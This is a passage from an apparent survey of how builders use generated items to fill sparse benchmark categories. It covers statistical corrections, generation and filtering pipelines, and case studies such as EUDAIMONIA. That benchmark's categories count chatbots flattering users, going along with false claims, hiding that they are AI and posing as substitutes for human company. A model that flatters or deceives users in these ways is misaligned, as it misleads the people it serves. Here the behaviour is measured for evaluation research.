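In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) show that adding generated data can sometimes give more accurate estimates of a model's accuracy on small groups than using the few real records alone. They worked with tables of records about people, where one such group was older Black people in a census dataset. They trained a generator on the whole real test set, then used it to produce extra records for the small group. The generator had learned relationships from everyone in the data and could apply them where records were few, much as partial pooling uses data from other categories.

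That generator had been trained on a sample of the population it was imitating. A language model that writes calendar queries has usually had no access to the company's logs, so its queries reflect what is typical in other data. van Breugel and colleagues also trained several generators and used the spread of the resulting scores to measure uncertainty. The spread captures only errors that differ between generators. If every generator writes queries so easy that they raise the score by 8 points, the spread will not show that error.

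Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, prove a limit on how far a model's true error rate can fall below its error rate on synthetic items. They divide the possible items into small regions and, within each region, compare the model's loss on a synthetic item with its loss on a real one (for a benchmark, the loss could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one). With large samples, the limit is the average of these differences. The limit depends only on the losses, so a stiffly worded query does no harm if the model handles it exactly as well as a natural one.

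The limit is hard to use on a rare category. If all calendar queries count as one region and the model gets 80% of them right, two random queries get different marks 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The limit would then be 32 points even for a perfect generator. Smaller regions give a tighter limit, but the theorem also requires synthetic items to fall into the regions in the same proportions as real ones, and 10 real queries are too few to check that.

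A builder can also make the error bars reflect the bias. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, study language models that simulate people's answers to survey and test questions. In their illustration, the true average is 0.4 and the simulated average is 0.6. With 6 or fewer simulated answers, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful, and with about 18 or more, it is too narrow and misses the true average. They therefore limit the number of simulated answers. To set the limit, they take similar questions that have real answers and find the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still contain the real averages often enough. For yes-or-no questions, that number measures how many real people the simulation is worth.

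A benchmark builder could adapt this by generating queries for categories that already have hundreds of real ones and measuring the gap between synthetic and real scores in each. If the gap is typically 8 points, the margin of error on a score from 200 synthetic calendar queries should be about 16 points either way instead of 4.5. This assumes that the generator is as good at writing rare requests as common ones, but it may well be worse, since rare requests are probably also rare in its training text.

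### Near-duplicates

Suppose the generator produces its 90 queries by rewording each of the 10 real ones nine times. The company now has 100 items, but they cover only 10 situations. If a model mishandles Delhi's half-hour offset in one query, it will probably mishandle it in the other nine versions.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the items in a group are, as the share of the variance in scores that lies between groups. At ρ = 0, variants of a query provide as much information as the same number of unrelated queries. At ρ = 1, a model gets the same score on every variant, so nine of the ten add no information.

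If each of the m items in a group has variance σ², the sum of their marks has variance mσ² from the items themselves, plus m(m − 1)ρσ² because each pair tends to rise and fall together. To get the variance of the group's average, divide by m²:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Independent items would have a variance of σ²/m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a standard tool of survey sampling, and dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.74 and groups of 10, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so 100 items have an effective sample size of about 13. At 80% accuracy the standard error is 11 points, compared with 4 for 100 independent items. Adding more variants hardly helps, since even ten thousand rewordings of each query would raise the effective sample size only to 13.5. Spreading 100 items over 50 situations, two for each, would raise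 it to 57.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for items that come in groups. They add a term to the ordinary variance for every pair of items in the same group, which is positive when both scores lie on the same side of the average. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Its questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88.

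### Templates and repositories

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the design effect on two benchmarks in November 2026. GSM-Symbolic, the more relevant one here, is itself synthetic. Its school mathematics problems come from templates that each produce many variants. Qiu had a small mathematics model attempt 20 variants of each of 250 templates, 64 times per variant. Qiu then drew 1,000 test sets of 100 problems for each design, changing only the number of templates the problems came from and keeping the mix of difficulty levels the same.

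| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every design, because its formula has no term for templates. With 10 templates, the score over the whole pool fell outside this interval about half the time. Someone comparing two models on such a test could easily see a 10-point difference due to chance alone.

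The value of 0.74 for ρ comes from this study. With this value, the simple formula predicts that going from 100 templates to 10 should multiply the standard deviation by √7.66, or 2.77, but the ratio was 3.52 on problems that Qiu had held back for checking. The prediction was too low because a test with 100 templates used up a large share of the small pool, so different draws were similar and the baseline was unusually stable. After Qiu corrected for the size of the pool, the prediction was 3.49. The simple formula is appropriate for a builder whose users could ask endless different things, because there is no such pool to use up.

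Qiu's figure is probably also too high for a benchmark that asks each question once. Qiu averaged 16 attempts per problem, which removed most of the model's inconsistency. With single attempts, more of the variance is random from item to item, so ρ is lower.

The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding systems on 500 tasks from 12 software repositories. Using the published results of 129 systems, Qiu found a typical ρ of about 0.04. Forty tasks drawn at random gave a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Taking 20 tasks from each of two repositories gave 9.0, about as precise as 26 random tasks. Taking five tasks from each of eight repositories was slightly better than drawing at random, because it kept any one repository from dominating by chance. Much of the repository effect came from differences in difficulty, and ρ fell to 0.012 once Qiu accounted for them. For the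 calendar category, this suggests that 10 different queries about Japan would reduce precision far less than 10 rewordings of one query. A filter that deletes items with similar wording may miss variants that share a template but look different.

Resampling whole groups fails when a test has very few of them. When all 40 tasks came from a single repository, the interval never contained the true score, because there was only one group to resample. Qiu therefore estimated ρ in advance, using 15 separate questions for GSM-Symbolic and the results of 10 earlier systems for SWE-bench, though three systems worked nearly as well. Multiplying the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) then brought coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated tests.

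That correction worked for pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but not for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts does. Coverage for pass@16 was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. The pilot estimates of ρ varied too much to plan with, from 0.00 to 0.61, and a pilot of 24 questions raised coverage with 10 templates only to 82%. Qiu gives two possible causes but can't fully separate them. The pilot may have been too small to estimate ρ for a score that isn't a simple average, or the formula may leave out features of the sampling that matter more for pass@16.

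Variants of the same seed query can also leak from the pilot into the test, a mistake that Qiu found and corrected. The first analysis separated the pilot from the test by template, but templates at different difficulty levels came from the same original questions. As a result, most of the pilot's questions were also in the test, and the pass@16 correction looked better than it was. Keeping all variants of a seed on the same side of the split prevents this leak.

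A good fit between formula and data doesn't prove that shared sources cause the extra variation, either. MATH-500 has no templates, so Qiu grouped its problems by subject and difficulty, and the formula still predicted the extra variation fairly well. That variation arose because the test sets had different mixes of subject and difficulty. When Qiu held the mix constant, the ordinary interval covered the true score 99% of the time. A builder should settle the mix of topics and difficulty before measuring ρ within it.

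### Weighting an enlarged category

Filling a category changes the overall score even if every item is perfect. Suppose a model gets 40% of calendar queries right and 90% of everything else. In the company's original sample of 2,000, with 10 calendar items, its expected score is

(1,990 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.4)/2,000 = 89.8%.

After the company adds 90 calendar items, it is

(1,990 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.4)/2,090 = 87.6%.

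Neither the model nor its users have changed. If the company expanded 20 such categories from 10 items to 100 each, and the model were equally weak in all of them, its score would fall from 85% to 64%.

Enlarging the benchmark can also change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose a second model gets 80% on calendar planning and 89% on everything else. It scores higher than the first model on the enlarged benchmark (88.6% to 87.6%) but lower across the company's real traffic (89.0% to 89.8%).

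The remedy is to multiply each category's score by its share of real use and add up the results:

0.995 × 90% + 0.005 × 40% = 89.8%.

An estimate of that share from 10 queries is rough, but the error hardly affects the total. If the true share were 0.9% instead of 0.5%, the overall score would move by 0.2 points. Natural weights also limit how much the generator's faults affect the total. If the calendar score is 8 points too high, the weighted total is only 0.04 points too high.

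Qiu's work on SWE-bench shows the same problem in practice. Drawing repositories with equal probability gave small ones more influence than their share of the 500 tasks, and the plain average came out 3 to 4 points too low. Reweighting the tasks by difficulty removed most of that bias and reduced the standard deviation.

A company might have good reasons to give calendar planning more than 0.5% of the weight, for example if mistakes there have serious consequences. It should then say that the total score weights categories by importance rather than typical use, and choose those weights deliberately, because the number of queries a generator happened to produce is a poor measure of importance.

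### Keeping only the items that models fail

Builders often discard items that every model gets right, since these don't help to compare models. But a score on the remaining items depends on how the builder chose them.

Suppose three models each get 80% of candidate calendar queries right and fail independently of one another. The builder keeps an item if at least one of them fails it. All three succeed on 0.8³ = 51.2% of the candidates, so 48.8% are kept. Each model failed 20% of the candidates, and all of those items are kept, so its score on the finished test is 1 − 0.2/0.488 = 59%. A fourth, equally good model whose failures are unrelated to theirs still gets 80%. It appears to lead by 21 points only because it was not used to select the items. If the models share some weaknesses, the fourth model's score falls too, but never below the average of the other three.

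*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) openly selects for difficulty. Professional linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, some with grammatical errors, and kept those that were hardest for current leading models. The best of more than 50 models scored only 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that models miss difficult errors, but not an estimate of how often they would miss an error in an ordinary document. Burkert and colleagues say they did not sample the sentences to reflect natural use.

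Even a filter for validity can select by difficulty. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, checks for questions that a model can answer from the answer choices alone. Across 12 datasets, accuracy was 84.5% on those questions and 69.0% on the rest. The gap narrows to 81.2% versus 70.3% when each dataset counts equally. Removing the flawed questions makes sense, but some of the gap probably arises because easy questions are also easier to guess. A realism filter also selects by difficulty if the queries it rejects are harder or easier than the ones it keeps.

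The builder can undo the selection by recording how many candidates failed the screen and testing models on a random sample of the rejected items. In the example with three models, each gets 59% on the 48.8% of items that survived and 100% on the rest, so the weighted average is 80% again. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of what changes when developers move from one commercial model to another, avoids most of the problem by screening whole benchmarks instead of single items. It tested 30 random items from each of 11 benchmarks and used the results only to choose three benchmarks. The main test then used new random samples from two of them and every item in the third.

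### Correcting many machine marks with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which often comes up in discussions of synthetic test data, combines many easily obtained but error-prone labels with a small number of reliable ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it for scientific data in *Prediction-Powered Inference*.

Suppose the company does find 1,100 real calendar queries but can pay people to mark the answers to only 100 of them. An LLM judge marks all 1,100. The estimate is

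(average machine mark on the 1,000 without human marks) − (average of machine mark minus human mark on the other 100).

If the judge passes 86% of the 1,000 answers, the uncorrected score is 86%. On the other 100, which people also graded, the judge passes 8 answers that people failed and fails 2 that people passed, so it overstates the pass rate by 6 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 80%.

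The standard error is

√(variance of machine marks/1,000 + variance of the differences/100),

or 3.3 points in this case, compared with 4.0 for the human marks alone. The 100 human marks are now worth about 148. The gain depends on how often the judge agrees with people, since the differences then vary little. If the judge were wrong on 30 of the 100 answers, the correction would add more noise than the extra marks removed, and the company would do better to ignore the judge. Later versions of the method therefore multiply the machine marks by a discount factor, which can fall to zero.

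In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' examples, showing that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms would require people to classify 449 galaxies without the method but only 189 with it. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to model evaluation. It raised the effective sample size by about 50% when used to estimate the accuracy of five image classifiers from a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones. Only the labels were synthetic, despite the paper's subtitle, *Using Synthetic Data for Model Evaluation*. The labelled and unlabelled pictures were all real and came from the same population.

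The method depends on that condition. If synthetic queries that are 8 points too easy replace the 1,000 real ones, the estimate is too high even with a perfect judge, because the method corrects only marking errors. The judge correctly passes 88% of the synthetic answers and agrees with the human markers on all 100 real ones. The correction is therefore zero and the estimate is 88%, although the model gets only 80% of real queries right.

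Corrections for a judge's errors can also fail if the human-marked set has a different share of right answers from the test set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that this difference is common, because people often build calibration sets to study a judge's mistakes, while test sets are meant to reflect realistic use. Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. On a calibration set where half the answers are right, it passes 62.5%, which is 12.5 points too high. On a test set where 80% are right, it passes 82%, and subtracting 12.5 points would give 69.5%. Using the two pass rates instead gives (82 − 30)/(95 − 30) = 80%, the correct accuracy, as long as those rates are the same in both sets. This is still the accuracy on the test's own queries, which may not resemble what users ask.

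Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to data with a different mix of inputs, but the analyst must know exactly how over- or under-represented each kind of input is. They knew this in their census example because they had skewed the sample towards women themselves. Nobody knows the corresponding figures for generated text. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) calls panels of simulated consumers "extreme nonprobability samples", because no sampling procedure selected their members, and argues for diagnosing how they differ from real people before correcting them. Reweighting also can't restore kinds of query that the generator never produces.

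In *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) present a way to use fully synthetic texts safely. They have a language model write each synthetic text from one particular real text. Their estimator uses this link to check how well results on the synthetic texts predict results on the real ones, and relies on the synthetic texts only to that extent. In large samples, useless synthetic texts don't make the estimates worse, though they warn that this guarantee may fail with very little data. Across eight analyses of social science data, the method had smaller errors than every alternative they tried, and it cut the mean squared error by more than half where human labels were scarcest.

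Like prediction-powered inference, their method also needs a large collection of real texts without human labels. A company with thousands of unlabeled calendar queries could save a lot of labeling this way. But if it has only 10, people can label them all in a few minutes, leaving no unlabeled real queries for either method.

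## Construction reports: how builders generate and screen the missing items

In the 2020 CheckList method, people wrote sentence templates with blanks, such as "I didn't [verb] the [thing]", and a program filled in the blanks to make hundreds of test sentences. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic had language models write 154 entire test sets to study how models behave.

Builders now tend to combine the two approaches by having a person or a program decide what each query should contain and a model write it. Their reports list the steps, the thresholds and the number of candidates that passed the filters. These details are good evidence that a procedure can fill a category and a fair guide to how many candidates it rejects, but they are weak evidence that the scores are right, because the items only had to pass filters the builder chose.

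### Combining attributes

Husain and Shankar advise deciding in advance how the messages should vary. They start by choosing a few attributes that differ between users, such as diet, cuisine and complexity for a recipe app. They recommend writing 20 combinations by hand, such as vegan, Italian and multi-step, and then having a model add more. In a separate prompt, the model turns each combination into a message. In their example, the vegan Italian combination becomes "I need a dairy-free lasagna recipe that I can prep the day ..."

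The query in that example doesn't test whether the app handles vegan requests, because a dairy-free lasagna can still contain beef. Filing the query under "vegan" could make the benchmark mark a correct answer wrong. Someone has to check each finished query against the combination it came from.

For calendar planning, the company might vary five things:

- people: two, three, or five and more
- time difference: whole hours, half hours, or across the date line
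- clocks: no change nearby, or a change that week
- task: convert a time, find a slot, or move a meeting
- style: terse or chatty

That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations. A model given "three people, half hours, no clock change, move a meeting, terse" could write "push the delhi oslo boston call back 2h, still ok for everyone?"

Listing every combination and deleting the impossible ones guarantees that odd cases are included. Asking a model for plausible combinations wastes less effort when most are impossible, but Husain and Shankar warn that it tends to miss rare scenarios, which is a serious drawback when filling a rare category. The full list, however, overrepresents clock changes. Half of its 108 combinations involve a clock change that week, which can only happen a few weeks a year. The company would have to weight the combinations, and it has only 10 real queries to base the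 weights on.

### Starting from a document

A builder can also give the model a document and ask for a question that the document answers. In *Generative Benchmarking*, a report from the search-database company Chroma, Hong, Troynikov and colleagues gave a model a passage saying that the film *Deliverance* was made mostly in Rabun County, Georgia. The model wrote "Where was the film Deliverance shot?" The passage contains the answer, so nobody has to label the item separately. For a technical support bot, they first used an LLM judge to discard documents that users were unlikely to ask about, then gave the writing model some background on the product and examples of real queries.

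Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search*, use a longer version of this process to build DelegSearchBench, which tests how well models search for and weigh information. They start from real user queries and retrieve documents for each. A model then uses the most authoritative ones to produce a new query, a short answer, the supporting passages and the reasoning steps. A second model, from a different family, writes misleading documents to go with each query. One of their illustrative queries is about the carbon accounting boundary in the 2018 version of an ISO standard. A misleading document for it could describe the 2006 version, which a model can rule out only by checking the year.

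For calendar queries, builders can start from the answer. A program picks three cities and a date and works out when their office hours overlap, then a model writes a message based on the result. If the program uses an up-to-date time-zone database, it will account for the dates when London isn't five hours ahead of New York.

This approach produces only queries that the documents can answer, while real users also ask things that no document covers. That would make it an awkward way to fill a category like BFCL's 884 items in which no available function fits.

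### Personas and syntax

A persona describes the person asking the query. Given "a night nurse in Manila whose sister lives in Toronto", a model might write "I finish at 7am manila time, is that too late to ring my sister in toronto". The persona adds a situation the builder might not have thought of.

*MiroEval* (2026) is a benchmark from the MiroMind Team for systems that write research reports. For each of 12 topics, a model receives recent headlines, some anonymized user queries and instructions to adopt a persona, such as an investor or a graduate student, and then writes 15 queries. The benchmark includes 35 of the resulting 180 queries.

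Models often write the persona into the query, as in "As a marketing professional coordinating with international stakeholders". Conditioning on syntax addresses this more directly by fixing the form of the message. For example, the instruction "three to six words, no verb, no capitals" might produce "9am denver osaka time". A builder can copy the forms from real queries in other categories, since people probably type about calendars much as they type about everything else. However, syntax changes only how a query is worded, so a model can still write the same question in 20 different forms.

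### Sampling from clusters of intents

*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), from the SeerRay Team, describes a phone assistant that operates real apps by tapping and typing. To write training tasks for it, annotators mapped each app's functions as a tree up to five levels deep. Picking functions from the tree at random produced queries that felt disjointed, so the team grouped common user intents into "behaviour buckets" and sampled mainly from those. A bucket about comparing products before buying, for instance, would combine search, price filters and the shopping cart. One sample query is to find well-reviewed Bluetooth earphones under 1,000 yuan and add the pair with the longest battery life to the cart.

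These buckets come from common intents and miss rare functions, so the team still samples directly from the tree to reach those. This produces plainer requests, such as "like this TikTok video". After filtering, a labelling step records which functions each query involves, so the team can count the functions it has covered.

Ten calendar queries are too few to cluster, but the company could cluster its ordinary scheduling queries, find that people often move a meeting because someone is ill or a flight is late, and ask a model to write queries about those situations across time zones. This assumes that people plan across time zones for roughly the same reasons as they do within one.

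### EUDAIMONIA's search for real queries

EUDAIMONIA, which Huang and colleagues published in May 2026 and have since updated, is a good case study because they searched hard for real queries before writing synthetic ones. The table shows how many messages remained after each stage of their search for the ten unhealthy behaviours.

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Public WildChat conversations | about 3.2 million |
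| English opening messages, without exact repeats | 1,442,077 |
| Casual chat, according to a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B | 560,969 |
| Behaviour present, according to Qwen3-VL-8B, then GPT-4o-mini, then Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,047 |
| After removing repeats and near-duplicates | 368 |
| After a check by hand | 322 |

At each stage the judge looked for the behaviour in ChatGPT's original reply, so a message that would have led another chatbot into flattery did not count if ChatGPT had answered it without flattery. To correct for this, Huang and colleagues had three further models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) answer each surviving query, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged those answers for all nine remaining behaviours. Each behaviour found in any of the three answers became an item to check for that query, which produced 960 checks from 322 queries.

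The counts show how many messages each judge rejected, but not how many good queries the small model missed. A builder can estimate that by running the strongest judge on a random sample of the rejects, but the sample has to be very large. If Claude had examined 3,000 rejected messages and found no good queries, the small model could still have missed up to one in every thousand messages, by the rule of three. Across 1.4 million messages, that is about 1,400 good queries, more than all the candidates the small model found.

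### EUDAIMONIA's rewrites

The other 647 queries are rewrites of near-misses, real messages that passed one of GPT-4o-mini's two tests and failed the other. Each was either casual chat with no bad behaviour in the reply, or a message outside casual chat whose reply did show bad behaviour. In an invented example where the behaviour is a chatbot presenting itself as a substitute for human company, the source might be "applying to nursing school again after failing last year, any tips". The rewrite could be "applying to nursing school again after failing last year, my family thinks its a waste and youre the only one i can talk to about it. any tips".

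The process runs as follows:

1. One of three models, picked at random (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6), receives the near-miss, three other near-misses and three real queries that did trigger the behaviour. It rewrites the message, keeping its topic and tone.
2. One of the three answering models, also picked at random, replies to the rewrite.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 judges the reply. If the behaviour is absent, the rewrite goes.
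4. Claude then compares the rewrite with three real queries and names the one least likely to come from a person. If it names the rewrite, the rewrite goes.
5. A program removes near-duplicates and any rewrite whose similarity to its source is below 0.75. That left 684.
6. People read the remainder and accepted 647.

Step 3 rejected 23,796 candidates and step 4 another 3,357. Huang and colleagues therefore needed at least 43 attempts for every rewrite they kept, which is affordable with a model but would be too expensive with paid writers.

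Because of step 3, EUDAIMONIA measures violation rates on provocative messages rather than ordinary ones. The three answering models, which helped to choose the items, violated 53.8% of their checks, compared with 45.1% for the other models. The three are older, which probably explains part of the gap.

The choice of writer mattered about as much. Models violated 40.4% of checks on rewrites by GPT-5.4, 44.7% on those by Claude and 49.4% on those by Gemini. If Huang and colleagues had used only one writer, their headline rates could have moved by several points, and they could not have told from the pipeline which rate was more accurate.

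Although each rewrite stayed close to its source, the set as a whole did not stay close to real use. Casual small talk makes up 47.8% of the real queries, while personal development makes up 45.7% of the rewrites. Even if every rewrite keeps its source's topic, the mix of topics will shift if the sources, or the ones that survive the filters, have a different mix from real queries.

### What EUDAIMONIA's categories ended up with

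The update adds 229 real conversations in which the bad behaviour first appears after the opening exchange. Huang and colleagues added no rewrites to this set, so it gives some idea of what the categories look like without them. The counts for opening messages below are approximate because they come from published percentages of the 3,147 checks.

| Behaviour | Opening messages, with rewrites | Later turns, real only |
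|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 588 | 159 |
| Imitating human speech | 576 | 153 |
| Hooks to keep the user chatting | 510 | 189 |
| Expressing emotions | 359 | 65 |
| Speaking as one of "us humans" | 305 | 67 |
| Going along with false claims | 264 | 42 |
| Failing to disclose that it is an AI | 208 | 10 |
| Inventing personal details | 186 | 20 |
| Replacing human relationships | 154 | 23 |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the second search covered only 55,207 conversations. But the difference at the bottom of the table is large enough to determine whether a score is usable. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 7 points with 208 items and 31 points with 10.

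Relabelling accounts for much of the second column. The search found only 9 cases of imitated human speech in later turns, and answers from three more models raised that to 153 without any new queries. For categories that depend on what a model does, it makes sense to try this before generating queries. It wouldn't help with calendar planning, because that category depends on what the user asks.

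The tenth behaviour, suggesting a new way to communicate without being asked, had no real cases, so Huang and colleagues dropped it. Their rewriting method needs three real examples to imitate, and their realism check needs three to compare against. Without these, any cases a model invented would have had no connection to anything a user had typed. The lack of real cases doesn't show that chatbots never do this, because ChatGPT wrote all of the replies and other products may promote phone calls and notifications more.

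### Why generators repeat themselves

A language model chooses each word from a probability distribution, and for a given prompt a few choices have most of the probability. Each call has no record of earlier ones, so if the company sends the same prompt 100 times, it gets 100 draws from the same short list of likely outputs.

Suppose each call to the model is equally likely to produce any of 50 calendar-planning situations. After 100 calls, the company can expect about 43 different situations, and another 100 calls would add only about six. Real generators produce some situations more often than others, so the actual totals would be lower. Raising the temperature varies the wording more than the ideas, so most builders instead change the prompt, using a new combination, persona or document each time.

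Models also reproduce text from their training data. The *Deliverance* question is nearly identical to "Where was the movie Deliverance filmed?", a query already in the public dataset that the passage came from. Hong and colleagues found that generated queries copied or lightly reworded existing ones in all nine public datasets they tried. In the English Wikipedia set, 11.91% of generated queries had a similarity above 0.9 to the existing query for the same passage. This is worse for a benchmark than ordinary repetition, because the models under test may have been trained on the original queries too.

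When Hong and colleagues showed the model the existing query and asked for a different one, average similarity fell from 0.716 to 0.628. A builder can do the same within a batch by listing the queries so far and asking for something new. However, pushing hard for novelty makes the batch less realistic. Real users repeat each other all the time, while a model that has already given the ordinary reasons for moving a meeting will start generating strange ones.

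### What duplicate filters catch and miss

The simplest filters compare words. One common measure finds the longest sequence of words that two queries share in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides the number of words in that sequence by the length of the queries. The two *Deliverance* questions have six words each and share four ("where was the … Deliverance"), so they score 0.67, and a filter with a cutoff of 0.7 would keep both.

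Embedding filters compare queries by meaning. An embedding model turns each query into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, and queries with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows and equals 1 when they point the same way. On one widely used embedding model, the *Deliverance* pair scores 0.973, so almost any cutoff would catch it.

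Huang and colleagues used a similarity cutoff of 0.85. Their program goes through the queries in a fixed order and drops any that is too similar to one it has already kept, so the order can affect which queries remain. Suppose B has a similarity of 0.86 to both A and C, while A and C have a similarity of 0.80 to each other. The program keeps A and C if A comes first, but only B if B comes first. A hand check then removed another 46 queries, some because they weren't in English and others because they were duplicates the program had missed.

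Both kinds of filter can delete items a builder would want. "Book a call for 3 pm London time on 20 March and tell me when it starts in New York" shares 18 of its 20 words with the same request for 10 April. The first call starts at 11 am in New York and the second at 10 am, and a model that ignores the clock change gets only the second one right. A builder needs both requests to test for that error.

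Similarity filters can also keep items that test the same thing. "Find an hour for Lisbon, Osaka and Denver" has almost no words in common with "mums in perth, my sisters in toronto and im in leeds, when can we all talk". One is about work and the other about family, so an embedding filter would probably keep both. But both require finding a time that works across three time zones, and a model that fails one will probably fail the other. Such items reduce the effective sample size. A better guard is to tag each item with the situation it came from and limit the number per situation.

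Even close paraphrases are not completely redundant. Huang and colleagues rewrote 18 real queries three times each, keeping similarity at 0.90 or higher, and tested six models on all the versions. The verdict changed in 71 of 324 comparisons (21.9%). Two unrelated queries would get different verdicts about half the time, since models violated nearly half of all checks in the benchmark. Some of the changes between paraphrases may not come from the wording, because the models ran at a temperature that makes their replies vary even when the query stays the same.

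### Checking validity

Yao and colleagues check each item by changing what a model has in front of it:

- With the query and the supporting documents, a model must find the right answer. If it can't, the query may be ambiguous, the answer wrong or the evidence incomplete.
- With the query alone, strong models must fail. If they succeed, they are answering from memory and the item doesn't test search.
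- Each document labelled irrelevant goes to a model with the query, to confirm that it holds no part of the answer.
- With the query and only the misleading documents, the item has to be a real test of telling good evidence from bad.

*MiroEval* uses a looser version of the second check, keeping a query only if a model answers it poorly without searching. This step cut 96 candidates to 50.

Checks like these go out of date. A fact that models couldn't recall in 2025 may be in the training data of models released in 2026, and an item that tests it would then stop measuring search. Like other validity filters, these checks also select by difficulty. The first removes the hardest items along with the broken ones, and the second removes items about well-known facts.

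Human reviewers can catch some faults that a model misses. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether image generators get facts right. One model writes prompts for each point of knowledge and another reviews them, returning failed prompts with reasons until there are enough good ones. For time zones, the reviewing model accepted "Show clock faces for Tokyo and Los Angeles in the morning." People rejected it because it could mean morning in either city or both. The suggested fix is to name a reference time, such as 8 am in Tokyo. That still leaves two right answers, because Los Angeles changes its clocks for daylight saving time and Tokyo doesn't. The time in Los Angeles would be 4 pm the day before in summer and 3 pm the day before in winter.

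Generating candidates until enough pass review can let in many bad items, and the risk is greatest in rare categories. Suppose the reviewer accepts 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. If half the candidates are good, 10% of the accepted items are bad. If the generator performs poorly in the category and only 5% of its candidates are good, 68% of the accepted items are bad, even though the category still fills up and the reviewer is just as accurate. Builders should therefore check the rejection rate for each category and read a sample by hand wherever the rate is unusually high.

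Category scores can be hard to interpret even when every item is valid. DelegSearchBench has six categories. Five each add a particular difficulty, such as judging which source to trust, and the sixth, "plain", adds none and serves as a control. With the supporting documents placed first, all nine models in that test scored lower on plain items (57% on average) than on items about trusting sources (80%). Since the plain category adds no difficulty, its queries must be harder for some other reason. The difference between two category scores thus partly reflects which queries the generator happened to write, even though every item passed the same checks.

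### How many items builders settle for

Some older benchmarks set a minimum number of questions per category. MMLU, from 2020, has at least 100 test questions in each of its 57 subjects. Of two safety benchmarks from 2024, SALAD-Bench has at least 200 questions in each category, while SORRY-Bench has 10 basic requests in each.

The table compares them with the 2026 benchmarks. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for a model that gets half the items right, assuming each item is scored as either right or wrong.

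| Benchmark | Items per category | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | at least 200 | 7 points or less |
| Huang and colleagues, opening messages | about 154 to 588 | 4 to 8 points |
| MMLU | at least 100 | 10 points or less |
| Yao and colleagues | 31 to 97 | 10 to 18 points |
| *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, test tasks | 6 to 16 | 25 to 40 points |
| SORRY-Bench | 10 | 31 points |
| *MiroEval*, eight smaller domains | 2 to 8 | 35 points or more |
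| Yu and colleagues | 6.8 on average | 38 points |

The counts for DelegSearchBench follow from its published scores, which have to correspond to whole numbers of items. The counts are 31, 42, 79, 86, 94 and 97, for a total of 429 items. The margins for MiroEval and the Xiaomi test somewhat overstate the uncertainty because both give partial credit.

MiroEval comes closest to filling gaps in real use. Besides its 35 generated queries, it has 65 that a model rewrote from patterns in real ones, with all names replaced. When choosing how to rewrite a query, the program gives a bonus to methods that exercise under-represented skills and a penalty to methods it has used often. All eight skills ended up with some coverage. However, a bonus changes the totals only slightly, and MiroEval's smaller domains still have far too few queries for separate scores. Three reviewers read a sample of the finished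 queries. By majority vote, they judged 94% of the rewritten ones and 90% of the generated ones sound, so three or four of the 35 generated queries are probably faulty.

The Xiaomi team had a working generator with its own realism filter but used it only for training data. Experts wrote all 100 test tasks, which avoids the faults of generated queries but leaves some sub-categories with as few as six tasks.

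KnowVis has an average of 6.8 cases for each of its 240 points of knowledge, which is too few to measure how well a model knows any one point but can still be useful for finding examples of failure. The points belong to a hierarchy topped by three broad domains, which average about 540 cases each and so give much steadier scores. A builder who can't properly fill a rare category, such as calendar items, could likewise publish a score for the broader category, "scheduling", and keep the calendar items as a list of failures for developers to read.

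## Controlled experiments: generated items against human-written or real ones

Researchers can check whether generated items give the right score by building the same test twice, once from generated items and once from real or human-written ones, and running the same models on both. The calendar example assumed a bias of 8 points. Experiments have measured gaps from almost nothing to more than 35 points, with models scoring higher on the generated items in some cases and lower in others.

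### Tables of records

Generated test data has done best on tables, such as patient records or lists of bank customers. Van Breugel and colleagues developed 3S Testing, which trains a generator on the real test set, and tried it on five medical and financial datasets. They compared its estimates with the tested model's accuracy on a much larger set of real records. For groups defined by two attributes, such as young women, estimates from the few real records were off by an average of 20.3 points, and estimates from the generated records by 11.9. A tester would need roughly three times as many real records to get the same improvement, though an error of 12 points is still large.

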